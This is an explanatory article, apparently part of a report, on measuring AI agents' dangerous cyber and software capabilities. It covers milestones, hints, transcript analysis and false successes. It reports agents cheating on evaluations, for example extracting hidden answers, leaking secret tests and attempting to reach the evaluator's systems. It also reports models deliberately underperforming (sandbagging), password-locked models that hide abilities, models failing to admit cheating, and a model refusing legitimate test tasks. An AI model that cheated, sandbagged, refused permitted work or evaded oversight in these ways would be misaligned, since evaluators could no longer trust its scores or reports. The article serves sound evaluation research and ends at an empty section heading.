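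Agents bypassed milestones for several reasons. In one task, the milestones used speeds in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. In another, an agent that had failed the earlier stages still had a one-in-twelve chance of guessing the next answer. Sometimes a model solved a stage but didn't submit the result. Milestones can also impose an order that the task doesn't need. In DeepMind's "Build product" task, the agent could have installed a web framework before signing up for an outside service, but the sign-up milestone came first.

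The method works best when the agent has almost no choice in how to do the task. To set up a Bitcoin wallet, for example, it has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address. There are usually more ways to carry out a break-in. An evaluator who set milestones for the practice shop would probably list finding the faulty search box, reading the administrator's password from the database and opening the administrator's page. An agent that guessed the password would reach the flag without completing the first two milestones.

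The estimate also depends on the state from which a stage starts. On the hardest of the ten tasks, only seven of 100 runs passed the first stage, and their programs were poor. The estimated success rate for the whole task was 0.1% when runs continued from those programs and 4.3% when they continued from a human-written solution. The measured rate under the stricter grading was 1%, but that was one success in 100 attempts, too few to show which estimate was closer.

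### What forty failures allow

An agent may also fail every run at every stage. Two Gemini 1.0 models did so on DeepMind's four-stage "Implement paper" task, with ten unaided runs each per stage. From each model's 40 failures, DeepMind calculated an upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of success in one complete attempt.

A persistent attacker would make more than one attempt. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate how many tries the same record allows before the attacker's chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. They count each try at a single stage separately. The result depends on what a failure costs:

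| After a failed try, the agent | Tries covered by the record |
|---|---|
| returns to the start of the task | 169 |
| keeps every completed stage | 10 |

If the success rate at every stage were 8.8%, all 40 runs would fail with probability (1 − 0.088)⁴⁰, or 2.5%, so 8.8% is the highest equal rate consistent with the record at this confidence level. An agent that returns to the start after a failure has to pass four stages in a row. Such a streak can begin at no more than *B* − 3 points in *B* tries, so the agent's chance of finishing is at most (*B* − 3) × 0.088⁴, which stays below 1% for up to 169 tries. (A computer-assisted calculation extends this to 185.) An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total. At 8.8% per try, its chance of getting them is 0.8% in ten tries and 1.2% in eleven.

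Many attacks are closer to the second case. A stolen password usually works again the next day, unless someone notices and changes it. So the one-in-2,700 figure could be right for a single attempt and still give little reassurance about an attacker who keeps what they gain from each attempt.

Both calculations also assume that the success rates measured for each stage limit the agent's chances throughout a real attack. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when the stages share a hidden cause. Suppose the shop's server runs a badly configured version on one day in ten. On those days every stage of the attack succeeds, and on the other days every stage fails. An evaluator who tests two stages on separate random days finds a 10% success rate at each and multiplies them to get 1%, but an agent that attempts both stages on the same day succeeds at both 10% of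 the time.

### Counting help in bits

If the agent never passed a particular stage, DeepMind's evaluators used a method called expert best-of-N. Each time the agent had to act, they sampled *N* possible continuations from the model, removed duplicates and ranked the rest from most to least probable. An expert read down the list and chose the first one that seemed likely to make progress, which the agent then carried out.

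The further down the list the expert had to go, the more help the agent had received. To put a number on this, DeepMind assumed in advance that the expert would choose position *i* with probability 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). That gives 1/2 for the first position, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third, and over an endless list the probabilities add up to 1. In information theory, identifying an outcome of probability *q* takes −log₂ *q* bits, so a choice at position *i* costs

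log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits.

If an agent needs three actions and the expert picks positions 1, 1 and 3, the help comes to 1 + 1 + 3.58 = 5.58 bits. The estimated chance of unaided success is then 2^(−5.58), or 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 = 1/48.

When Højmark and colleagues tried this on their ten tasks, with 16 continuations at each step, the estimates were far too low. Their correlation with the real success rates was about 0.2, which can't be distinguished from zero with so few tasks. In the easiest task, the agent had to submit the number 1 and then keep doubling it. GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert best-of-N estimate was 0.4%, lower than the 0.8% estimate for a task that the same model solved 3% of the time.

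The expert best-of-N formula counts at least one bit for every step, even if all 16 continuations would have worked. It therefore never multiplies the estimate by more than 1/2, although the correct factor for a step that almost always goes right is close to 1. The doubling task has eight stages, so choosing the first continuation at every stage gives an estimate of 1/2⁸, or 0.4%. As a result, long, easy tasks look harder than short, difficult ones. The researchers also left out assisted attempts that failed, which should have raised the estimates, but the estimates were still too low.

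No formula can reliably convert a total number of bits into a success rate. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" after fixing a bug. Each step adds to the total but hardly changes the agent's chance of success. With enough of these steps, the easy task has the same total as a hard one, although the success rates are still very different.

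The totals may still be useful for comparing two models on the same task with the same expert. But the results depend heavily on who the expert is, and someone has to read a long list of options at every step.

### Counting the useful options

The same researchers proposed an alternative, the Expert Completion Ratio. The expert again reads a set of sampled continuations at each step, but records the share that would make progress before continuing from the best one. Multiplying these shares gives the estimate for the whole task, so a step where every continuation is useful no longer lowers the result. If 3 of 10 continuations are useful at the first step, all 10 at the second and 5 at the third, the estimate is 0.3 × 1 × 0.5, or 15%.

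The table compares the three methods on the ten tasks. The success rates count only the final answer.

| Task | Success rate in 100 attempts | Milestone method | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifying a program twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Marathon pace | 25% | 17.6% | Under 0.1% | 8.2% |
| Fibonacci square | 29% | 24.8% | 1.7% | 36.6% |
| Debugging a program | 40% | 36.4% | 5.0% | 29.8% |
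| Secret Santa | 48% | 31.7% | 1.7% | 36.4% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 66.6% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| Puzzles in folders | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% | 36.7% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| Food sales | 95% | 76.9% | 5.5% | 69.6% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% | 98.4% |

On average, expert best-of-N misestimated the success rate by 55 percentage points, the Expert Completion Ratio by 20 and the milestone method by 14. The Expert Completion Ratio clearly improved on expert best-of-N, the method it was meant to replace. The milestone method was more accurate on these tasks, but the researchers had designed them to have an obvious sequence of stages, and the Expert Completion Ratio can also be used where no such sequence exists.

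The estimate relies on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that continuations the expert rejects would never lead to success. This makes the estimate too low when an agent can recover from a mistake, and newer models are probably better at that than GPT-4o was. The second is that every useful continuation leads to an equally good position. The expert always follows the best one, so later steps may look easier than they would be for an agent choosing on its own, which would make the estimate too high. An evaluator can't tell which error is larger without knowing the true success rate.

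A short list of options will also usually miss rare behaviour. If a useful action comes up 1% of the time, ten continuations have only about a 10% chance of including it. The ten tasks don't test the methods on behaviour this rare, because even the hardest task had a 3% success rate. The researchers advised against using any method except repeated attempts at the whole task for critical decisions.

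### What hints add for newer models

Hints can show which part of a task is holding an agent back, even when they can't show how often it would succeed unaided. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models on two sets of cyber tasks with three levels of help. One set has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. The other has eight simulated company networks, in which the agent tries to take over as many machines as it can.

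Without hints, the agent received only the address of its target. On the web tasks, the first hint listed the vulnerable pages, and the second added the type of each vulnerability. On the networks, the first hint was a map, and the second added specific weaknesses, such as known software flaws or the location of a leaked password. The table gives the average single-attempt success rate, in percent, over three attempts.

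| Model | Web, no hint | Web, pages | Web, pages and types | Network, no hint | Network, map | Network, map and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 32.5 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 30.1 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 16.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
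| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0 | 12.1 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 13.0 |

Listing the vulnerable pages raised the average success rate on the web tasks from 10% to 19%. Adding the type of vulnerability raised it only to 20%, so finding the right page seems to have been a bigger obstacle than knowing what to look for. GPT-5.5's unaided results also suggest this, since it found 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six away.

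Giving the agents a map of the machines on the networks made no clear difference. The reported scores suggest 41 targets in total, so each is worth about 2.4 percentage points, and most of the small changes in the table could be noise. Also telling the agents about specific weaknesses raised the average score from 14% to 23%. These agents could do more once they knew what to attack, which the map alone didn't show.

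Two more attempts helped unaided agents about as much as the fullest hints did. Across the six models, agents given three attempts without hints found an average of 20% of the web vulnerabilities at least once and reached 23% of the network targets, which matches the averages for a single attempt with the fullest hints. Combining hints with repeated attempts helped further, and GPT-5.5 reached 68% of the network targets with three attempts and the fullest hints. Some of the benefit of hints on the web tasks may also have come from saving steps. Each attempt stopped after 150 steps, and with a larger budget the agents might have found more of the pages themselves.

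One failure shows where more targeted help could be useful. To get through one of the networks, an agent had to break into the company's wiki, search it for passwords, use them to read a program's source code and exploit a new flaw in that program. The unaided agents broke into the wiki but didn't search it thoroughly enough to find the passwords. Liu and colleagues then tried PentestGPT-V2, a scaffold designed for security testing, and it failed too. An evaluator could give the agent the passwords and let it continue. If it then found the flaw in the source code, poor searching would explain the failure, and a line in the prompt might fix that. If it didn't, better searching alone would not be enough.

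### When the score measures the helper

If an evaluator tells the agent exactly what to type into the practice shop's search box, the agent only has to copy the text, so its success would show the evaluator's ability to break into the shop rather than its own. The earlier advice to test every input field before guessing passwords is different, because someone could give it without knowing where the fault is.

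Competitions often forbid hints. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag contest that barred entrants from using hints about the solution to revise their prompts. The analysis treated runs that used such hints as invalid, even when they produced the right flag, because nobody could tell which steps the agent had found for itself.

An evaluator can also measure partial progress without helping the agent. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) divides each capture-the-flag challenge into checkpoints, based on a published solution, and counts how many the agent reaches. This keeps a helper's knowledge out of the score. But if the agent gets stuck at the second checkpoint, the score doesn't show whether it could have managed the rest.

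Some human help belongs in a safety test, as long as the people in the threat model could provide the same help. Of the 110 web vulnerabilities in *AgentCyberRange*, 56 were already public, so an attacker could have learned about them from a database of known flaws. The other 54 were either undisclosed (18) or planted by the researchers (36), so for these the list of vulnerable pages gave the agents information that an outside attacker would not normally have.

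Whether human help makes a test realistic or misleading depends on the threat model. A skilled criminal who uses an agent as a tool can choose among its suggestions and correct its queries, so a test without that help would understate the danger. But if the concern is an agent acting with no human involvement, a success with help doesn't show that the agent could carry out the whole attack alone.

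Evaluators can check how much of the answer the help contains by giving the same help to a weaker model. With the fullest hints, Kimi-2.6 succeeded on only 10% of the web tasks and 13% of the network targets, compared with 33% and 46% for GPT-5.5. The hints alone were clearly not enough, and much of the result depended on the agent. When the helper is an expert, the evaluator should also have that person try the task without the agent. If the expert does just as well in the same time, the assisted score is not evidence that the agent adds to the danger.

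## Which failures and which successes should count?

Evaluators can raise an agent's score by fixing a broken tool or by supplying half of the attack themselves. To allow the repair but not the help with the attack, they need to set rules, before seeing the results, about which failures they may correct. METR's 2024 guidelines on elicitation set out one procedure for doing this.

### Sorting the failures

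The evaluator divides the tasks into a development set, for improving the agent, and a test set, for measuring it. METR then recommends four steps:

1. Train the model at least to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold available.
2. Run the agent on the development tasks and work on the most important causes of failure. Stop once the easily fixed faults are gone and either every major type of failure has had attention or the top five have and new types keep appearing.
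3. Run the agent on the test tasks and read the transcript of every attempt that fell short of the best possible score.
4. Sort those failures into three categories and repair only what the rules allow.

| Category | Examples | What happens on a test task |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious failure | The agent waits for a person to approve its plan, though nobody is there. It submits an answer unchecked with most of its budget left. | The evaluator fixes the fault and reruns the task, repairs it by hand and lets the agent continue, or counts the attempt as a success. |
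| Real failure | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. It loses track of information from earlier in a long attempt. | The evaluator leaves it as a failure, after trying to prevent such failures on the development tasks. |
| Trade-off | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Its browser can't read one unusual website. | The evaluator either repairs it like a spurious failure, or works on the cause during development and leaves any cases that remain. |

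A failure is spurious if a small fix removes it and the same fix would work on nearly any kind of task. When the fault lies in the model's habits, METR also checks whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct the mistake, and whether the mistake recurs in the same direction. For example, an agent that always underestimates how hard a task is has a bad habit, which a little training might remove. If it guesses too high on some tasks and too low on others, it is probably bad at judging difficulty, which is a real failure.

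The failure on the practice web shop is hard to classify. The scaffold shortened a long database table and cut out the administrator's password. METR lists shortening that hides important information as a trade-off, because an agent that keeps everything may run out of room in its context window on other tasks. But saving the full output to a searchable file would help on almost any task, which makes the same failure look spurious.

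How an evaluator corrects for a failure can matter more than the failure's category. Suppose an agent attempts the shop 20 times. It succeeds twice, refuses six times, and makes a proper attempt but fails 12 times. The success rate is 10% if the refusals count as failures and 40% if they count as successes. If the evaluator trains the agent not to refuse and reruns those six attempts, the expected rate is about 14%, assuming the agent then succeeds as often as it did when it tried. METR's rules permit both the 14% and the 40%. The 40% is a cautious allowance for successes nobody observed, and a report that uses it should say so.

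METR described the guidelines as informed guesses. It had not confirmed by experiment that the three categories are natural groupings, or that failures in each respond to further work as the guidelines assume. It warned that wrongly sorted failures could make the score too high or too low. It also warned that the procedure takes a lot of labour, although it hoped a small, experienced team could finish within a month.

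A direct test would be to sort an agent's failures into "spurious" and "real" ones, give another team more time to improve the agent, and see whether only the spurious ones disappear. METR's later evaluations and AISI's study of transcripts both use the idea of a spurious failure, but neither makes that comparison.

### What transcripts have revealed

AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, published in October 2025, covers 6,390 attempts by nine models, each of which tried 71 private capture-the-flag tasks ten times. AISI labelled the models' two developers A and B and numbered each developer's models from oldest to newest. The newest, A4 and B5, solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

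| Possible cause of failure | What AISI found |
|---|---|
| Refusal | 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's contained an outright refusal. A usage-policy warning appeared in 31% of B5's. |
| Early surrender | In ten unsolved tasks, 20% to 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 declared the task impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do. |
| Tool errors | Almost no tool calls were badly formed, but B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages. |

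These figures are shares of transcripts or messages. AISI doesn't report what share of the failures each cause explains, or whether the models would have solved more tasks without these problems. AISI's shorter summary, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, attributes the 10% refusal rate and the policy warnings to two different agents, while the full study attributes both to B5.

B4's refusals were the most serious fault. In the affected transcripts, 95% of B4's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", and it usually entered them into the tool for submitting flags. It used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

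How much this lowered B4's score depends on how the refusals were distributed across tasks. If they were spread evenly, B4 had about seven proper attempts at each task instead of ten, which would have only slightly changed the share of tasks solved at least once. If they always occurred on the same tasks, B4 never really tried 30% of the suite. AISI examined one failed attempt on each of ten tasks that no model had solved, and B4 had barely used the command line or Python on seven of them. If B4 refused 30% of attempts at random, seven or more out of ten would be refusals only about 1% of the time. So the refusals were probably concentrated on certain tasks, and more attempts would not have helped much on those tasks.

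The study also shows why evaluators should use more than one method. A search for set phrases found refusals in 10% of B5's transcripts. AISI then had another model scan ten failed attempts by each agent for signs of refusing or giving up, and it found almost none for B5. If a fault affects one transcript in ten, a random sample of ten will miss it 35% of the time. Each scan of 90 transcripts cost about £30, so scanning all 6,390 for one kind of fault would have cost roughly £2,100 at most.

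Tool problems were more common in other evaluations. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations in which tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and a cyber test on which installing missing Python packages raised performance by 10%.

They also examined the airline tasks in τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer and must follow the company's policy. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were faulty. For example, some answer keys required a cancellation that the policy forbade, and grading errors caused some correct actions to be marked wrong. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

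Those two averages imply a pass^5 of 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so nearly all of the increase comes from removing tasks that agents hardly ever passed five times in a row. The new average doesn't show how the agents would have done on repaired versions. Kirgis and colleagues also began with tasks that nearly every agent failed and looked for faults only in failed attempts, so any faults that let agents pass too easily would have remained.

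Models can help with this reading, but they label too many sound tasks as faulty. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but wrongly flagged 12 sound ones, so an evaluator who accepted its verdicts would have discarded nearly half of the sound tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 of the faulty tasks and wrongly flagged nine sound ones. Human reviewers also disagree with each other. A separate manual review by researchers at Amazon reached the same verdict as Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50 tasks.

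### How repeated attempts multiply false successes

Suppose the flag in the practice shop is a four-digit code, and the scaffold accepts up to 100 guesses per attempt. An agent that knows nothing about security has a 1% chance of finding the flag in one attempt. In 100 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

On a suite of 50 tasks with the same weakness, the agent would "solve" about 32. Repeated attempts therefore uncover rare flukes as efficiently as rare skills.

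Requiring two successes, as in AISI's measure of reach, helps when there are few attempts. With five attempts, it reduces the chance of a false result on such a task from 4.9% to 0.1%. With 100 attempts, the chance is still 26%.

Long random flags and a limit on submissions prevent most guessing. AISI's transcript study did not limit submissions. It checked that no attempt had ended after a single message, which would have suggested a lucky first guess or a broken grader, but this check would miss a later lucky guess. METR's guidelines add two warning signs: success on a task much harder than the others the agent can do, and scores that vary widely between attempts, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10.

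A faulty grader can be a worse problem than a lucky guess because it may accept the same wrong answer every time. For example, if an agent has to repair a program and the grader checks only that the program no longer crashes, the agent can pass by deleting the program's contents. This false success will recur as reliably as a genuine one, so repeated attempts make it look more convincing.

A model can also succeed repeatedly by reproducing a published solution it memorised during training. METR advises evaluators to exclude a task for this reason only if they have specific evidence, such as long word-for-word quotations, or a perfect program written in one go where even a skilled person would need to test and correct their work. A surprisingly high score isn't enough, because excluding tasks on that basis would let evaluators discard the results that matter most.

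The answers can also leak through the scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes an agent in τ-bench's official software whose prompt included worked examples from the benchmark. The researchers discovered this only after evaluating the agent.

Agents with internet access may look up the answer. Kirgis and colleagues mention cyber tests in which agents found the flags in online write-ups. Whether such a success should count depends on the threat model. A real attacker can look up a known flaw in the software a company runs, but won't find the password to its private network published online. An evaluator could block pages about the test and still let the agent read about the flaw.

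### When the agent cheats

Agents produce some false successes by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, counts an action as cheating if it is a shortcut to the goal that falls outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. Agents in AISI's cyber tests searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't the target and probed the evaluation software for the answer.

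Every model AISI tested for this behaviour sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. The rates cover attempts, whether or not they worked, and AISI treats them as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in its published capability results.

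Asking the model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for that review. Models didn't consistently acknowledge cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning also often omitted the cheating.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that an evaluation exists to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and a trick that depends on the test software may not work anywhere else. This is a good reason not to count the trick towards the task score, even though a real attacker wouldn't care about the rules of an exercise. In a cyber evaluation, however, the trick may itself be an attack. In one misconfigured AISI test that was impossible to solve, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. It could not count as a solution, but it is relevant to whether the model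 is dangerous, so evaluators should record such an event separately, as evidence about a different skill.

Cheating can also leave an evaluation without a usable result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. On one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, it revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. METR calculated the 50% time horizon (the length of task on which the agent succeeds half the time) in three ways.

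| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure treats the agent as unable to solve those tasks honestly, when it may have just taken the easier route. Any cheating that METR missed also still counts as success. Leaving the cheating attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong agent. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success gave a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

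METR still concluded that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared.

How cheating was scored changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol more than twentyfold, but it had mattered much less seven months earlier. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, a monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts, and human reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating. Scoring those 14 as failures lowered the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

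A better remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the task, so that there are honest attempts to count. But the agent may find another loophole, and METR suspects that the wording of the prompt and task instructions also affects how often agents cheat.

### Restraining both kinds of correction

Excusing failures generously and accepting successes uncritically both raise the score. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR read many failed attempts and identified seven tasks that were broken or unclear. Excluding them raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Also counting cheating attempts as successes raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly double the original figure.

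METR called its check "highly biased" because it had examined only the failures. Leaving out the seven tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by the same proportion, about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. A biased correction therefore does less harm when comparing models than when judging whether one model has crossed a fixed threshold.

Choosing the best result on each task has a similar effect. METR calculated a time horizon of about 10 hours, or more than 15 without the seven tasks, for an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent on every task. METR warned that this method rewards whichever agent was luckiest on each task, and may include cheating. An evaluator who keeps the best result from several scaffolds should therefore rerun the winning scaffold before believing the result.

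METR's 2024 rules guard mainly against an evaluator who wants a low score. Evaluators may not lower the total by choosing which attempts to exclude or rerun. To prevent them from dismissing successes as spurious, METR recommends changing and rerunning a task only if its code clearly departs from the specification, or if people who repeat it now find it much easier than before. The rules for outside reviewers focus on whether each recorded failure should count. An evaluator who hopes to show that a model is dangerous wants a high score, so reviewers need to examine the successes just as carefully.

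*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, applied one standard to both failures and successes. Its creators, with a model's help, gave all 1,300 attempts a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Honest work scored near 0, a first step towards an exploit about 0.3, and a deliberate bypass of the grader in the finished work at least 0.85. The middle of the scale is useful because an agent may look for a loophole, fail to find one and then solve the task properly.

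Other evaluations check for one kind of cheating at a time. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a model-based judge that reviewed the work of five agents and raised 23 flags for misuse of test data. Such judges can be wrong, so a person should confirm each case before changing the score. METR did this and rejected 13 of its monitor's 27 flags.

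Evaluators can use fresh test tasks to check whether the repairs work beyond the tasks that inspired them. If the agent does much better on the development set than on the test set, the evaluator may have tailored it too closely to the development tasks. METR suggests then also testing a less tailored version, in case the tailoring is lowering the test score. It also recommends checking the whole procedure on a well-known model. If that model scores far above its known abilities, the repairs have probably gone too far.

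A second team provides a more demanding check. METR asks evaluators to declare that they don't expect another team to improve their results significantly, and ideally another team then tries. If the second team succeeds within a few days, the first probably left some easily fixed failures in place. If the second team also labels a mixed sample of successes and failures without seeing the first team's labels, any differences will show how much the score depends on judgement. Even two careful teams may miss a model that fails on purpose.

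A single success in 100 attempts needs closer inspection than any other result, because it may decide whether the evaluator reports that the agent can do the task. Repeating the attempt is not enough, since a lucky guess and a rare skill can both succeed once in a hundred attempts. In the practice shop, the evaluator could start a fresh copy of the machines, replace the flag with a new random string and rerun the agent's recorded commands. If the commands retrieve the new flag, the agent didn't guess or memorise the old one. The evaluator would still need to check the transcript to confirm that the commands went through the shop's search box and not through a flaw in the test software. If the commands fail, the success may still have been genuine, because a new copy of the shop can behave slightly differently. The evaluator should then restart the agent from just before the decisive step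 and see whether it can break in again.

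## What if the model is holding back?

A model that can break into the practice web shop nine times out of ten might recognise the exercise as a safety test and fail on purpose. It could open the shop, try a few harmless inputs and report that it found no weakness. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging. An evaluator can usually spot a refusal in the transcript and fix it as a spurious failure, but sandbagging may look like an honest attempt.

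### Why more attempts may not help

Let *a* be the agent's success rate when the model tries, and *s* the probability that the model holds back on any one test attempt. If holding back always leads to failure, the success rate on the test is

(1 − *s*) × *a*.

With *a* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.95, the test success rate is 4.5%, and 100 attempts have a 99% chance of including at least one success. At *s* = 0.999, that chance drops to 9%. At *s* = 1 it is zero, however many attempts the evaluator makes.

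If a model always holds back, the 3% upper bound from a hundred failures is correct for the test but doesn't constrain *a*. An attacker who uses the same model in a setting where it doesn't hold back would succeed nine times in ten. Enough repeated attempts reveal an agent's limits when those limits cause random failures, but deliberate failures all come from one decision, which further attempts mostly repeat.

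### A stand-in for the user or for the model

Redwood Research separates two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most a person could get out of a model by prompting it, training it or building a scaffold. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerous a model could become if real use brings out behaviour that the test did not. Both rely on a substitute that should be at least as dangerous as what it replaces. A team of skilled testers can stand in for a criminal, and a version of the model prepared to show its full ability can stand in for one that may be holding back.

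Repeated attempts mainly help evaluators bound what a human could get the model to do, since a criminal can also retry. If the model is holding back, more attempts help only if it does so inconsistently, as in the example with *s* = 0.95, where a single success would reveal the capability.

Redwood Research considers two ways to guard against a model that behaves differently in use than in testing. The first is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to comply even with harmful requests. This training should remove unwanted behavior that appears across many tasks, such as a general reluctance to do harm, but it might not remove sandbagging that is limited to a few important tests.

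The second is to train the model on the dangerous task itself, as a developer would in worst-case training before publishing a model's weights. This works only if the model also holds back on the training tasks and the training penalises it for doing so. Suppose an evaluator randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back on only one of the ten, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test half, in which case training never directly penalises the model for holding back.

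Training can also fail because the examples are too poor. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to copy the humans might therefore do worse than it would with its own strategy.

### Models trained to hide an ability

To test whether training recovers a hidden ability, researchers need models known to have one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. On programming problems, for example, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model imitated the poor answers of Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion parameters. The researchers then tried to recover the better performance without using the password.

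| What the researchers trained with | What they recovered |
|---|---|
| Good answers to tasks that need long responses | Four examples worked nearly as well as 512, and one was often enough for most of the gain |
| Good answers to multiple-choice questions | Most of the ability, but only with a few hundred examples |
| Answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B | More than Llama 7B's own performance, but often far less than the hidden ability |
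| Good answers from only one locked subject | Usually the ability in other locked subjects too, even those with a different password |
| Good answers from a subject that was never locked | Little |
| No answers, only a check of whether each attempt was correct | Most of the ability on programming, but little when the model's visible performance was too poor |

Multiple-choice questions probably needed more examples because a model can learn much less from a single letter than from a full program. On one long-answer task, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, even good examples left a gap. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest the model couldn't imitate those examples well.

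The poor results with weak examples matter most for advanced models. In 2024, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after training it on examples from an earlier Claude model, and Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their findings weaken the evidence from such tests. If a model is better at a task than any available expert or older model, nobody can supply good examples. An evaluator can still use reinforcement learning, but only if the model sometimes succeeds. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning worked poorly for models that imitated Pythia-1B, because they found so few correct answers, and it failed altogether for models that imitated random text.

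The table also suggests that harmless training tasks can't always substitute for dangerous ones. Training on one locked subject unlocked others, but training on a subject where the model wasn't holding back was not very effective. An evaluator who trains a model on ordinary programming can't assume the training will also unlock an ability the model hides only in hacking tests.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared elicitation techniques on ordinary password-locked models and models with a more robust lock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the models with the more robust lock. *The Elicitation Game* therefore recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators can use it, although combining techniques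 also seemed to help.

Breaking into the practice shop is more like the programming task than a multiple-choice test, because the agent has to write a long series of working commands. If the pattern holds for agents, better prompts alone are unlikely to recover a well-hidden ability, which leaves an outside evaluator who can prompt a model but not train it in a weak position.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that specially prepared models could resist elicitation by reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning on worked examples quickly recovered their abilities.

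### From planted passwords to ordinary models

An elicitation technique that can't recover a planted ability is clearly unreliable, but recovering one is weaker evidence that the technique is reliable. Greenblatt and colleagues had first trained their models to do the tasks well, so the hidden behaviour may have been unusually easy to recover. The password also made the rule for hiding very simple. A model that learned to hold back by itself might do so for more complicated reasons that depend on the context.

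One experiment tested part of this concern. The researchers trained very small models from scratch with the password already in the training data, so the models learned to hide the ability during their initial training rather than afterwards. Recovering the ability took two to four times as much data as for models locked after training, but still only a few examples. This is reassuring about how deeply a lock can be built in, at least for models with 18 million parameters on a toy task.

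Redwood Research makes a more general argument for optimism. If a model fails because it reasons that it should look harmless, training can improve its score by removing that one line of reasoning, which should take few examples. The argument doesn't depend on how the reasoning arose, and experiments with several kinds of hiding could support it. But these experiments can check only for abilities that researchers already know how to elicit, because they can't build a test case for an ability that nobody can elicit.

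More recent experiments show that the training environment matters too. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models*, when researchers tried to train sandbagging away with feedback from a very weak supervisor, the share of the model's true ability they recovered fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics questions and from 99% to 60% on science questions. In some runs, supervised training reduced the sandbagging, but reinforcement learning then partly brought it back because the model learned to answer correctly in training while still holding back in deployment. The Decoder concludes that a model must not be able to tell training from deployment, even by the format of the prompt. Evaluators likewise need to ensure that a model can't tell the training tasks from the final test.

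### Do current models sandbag?

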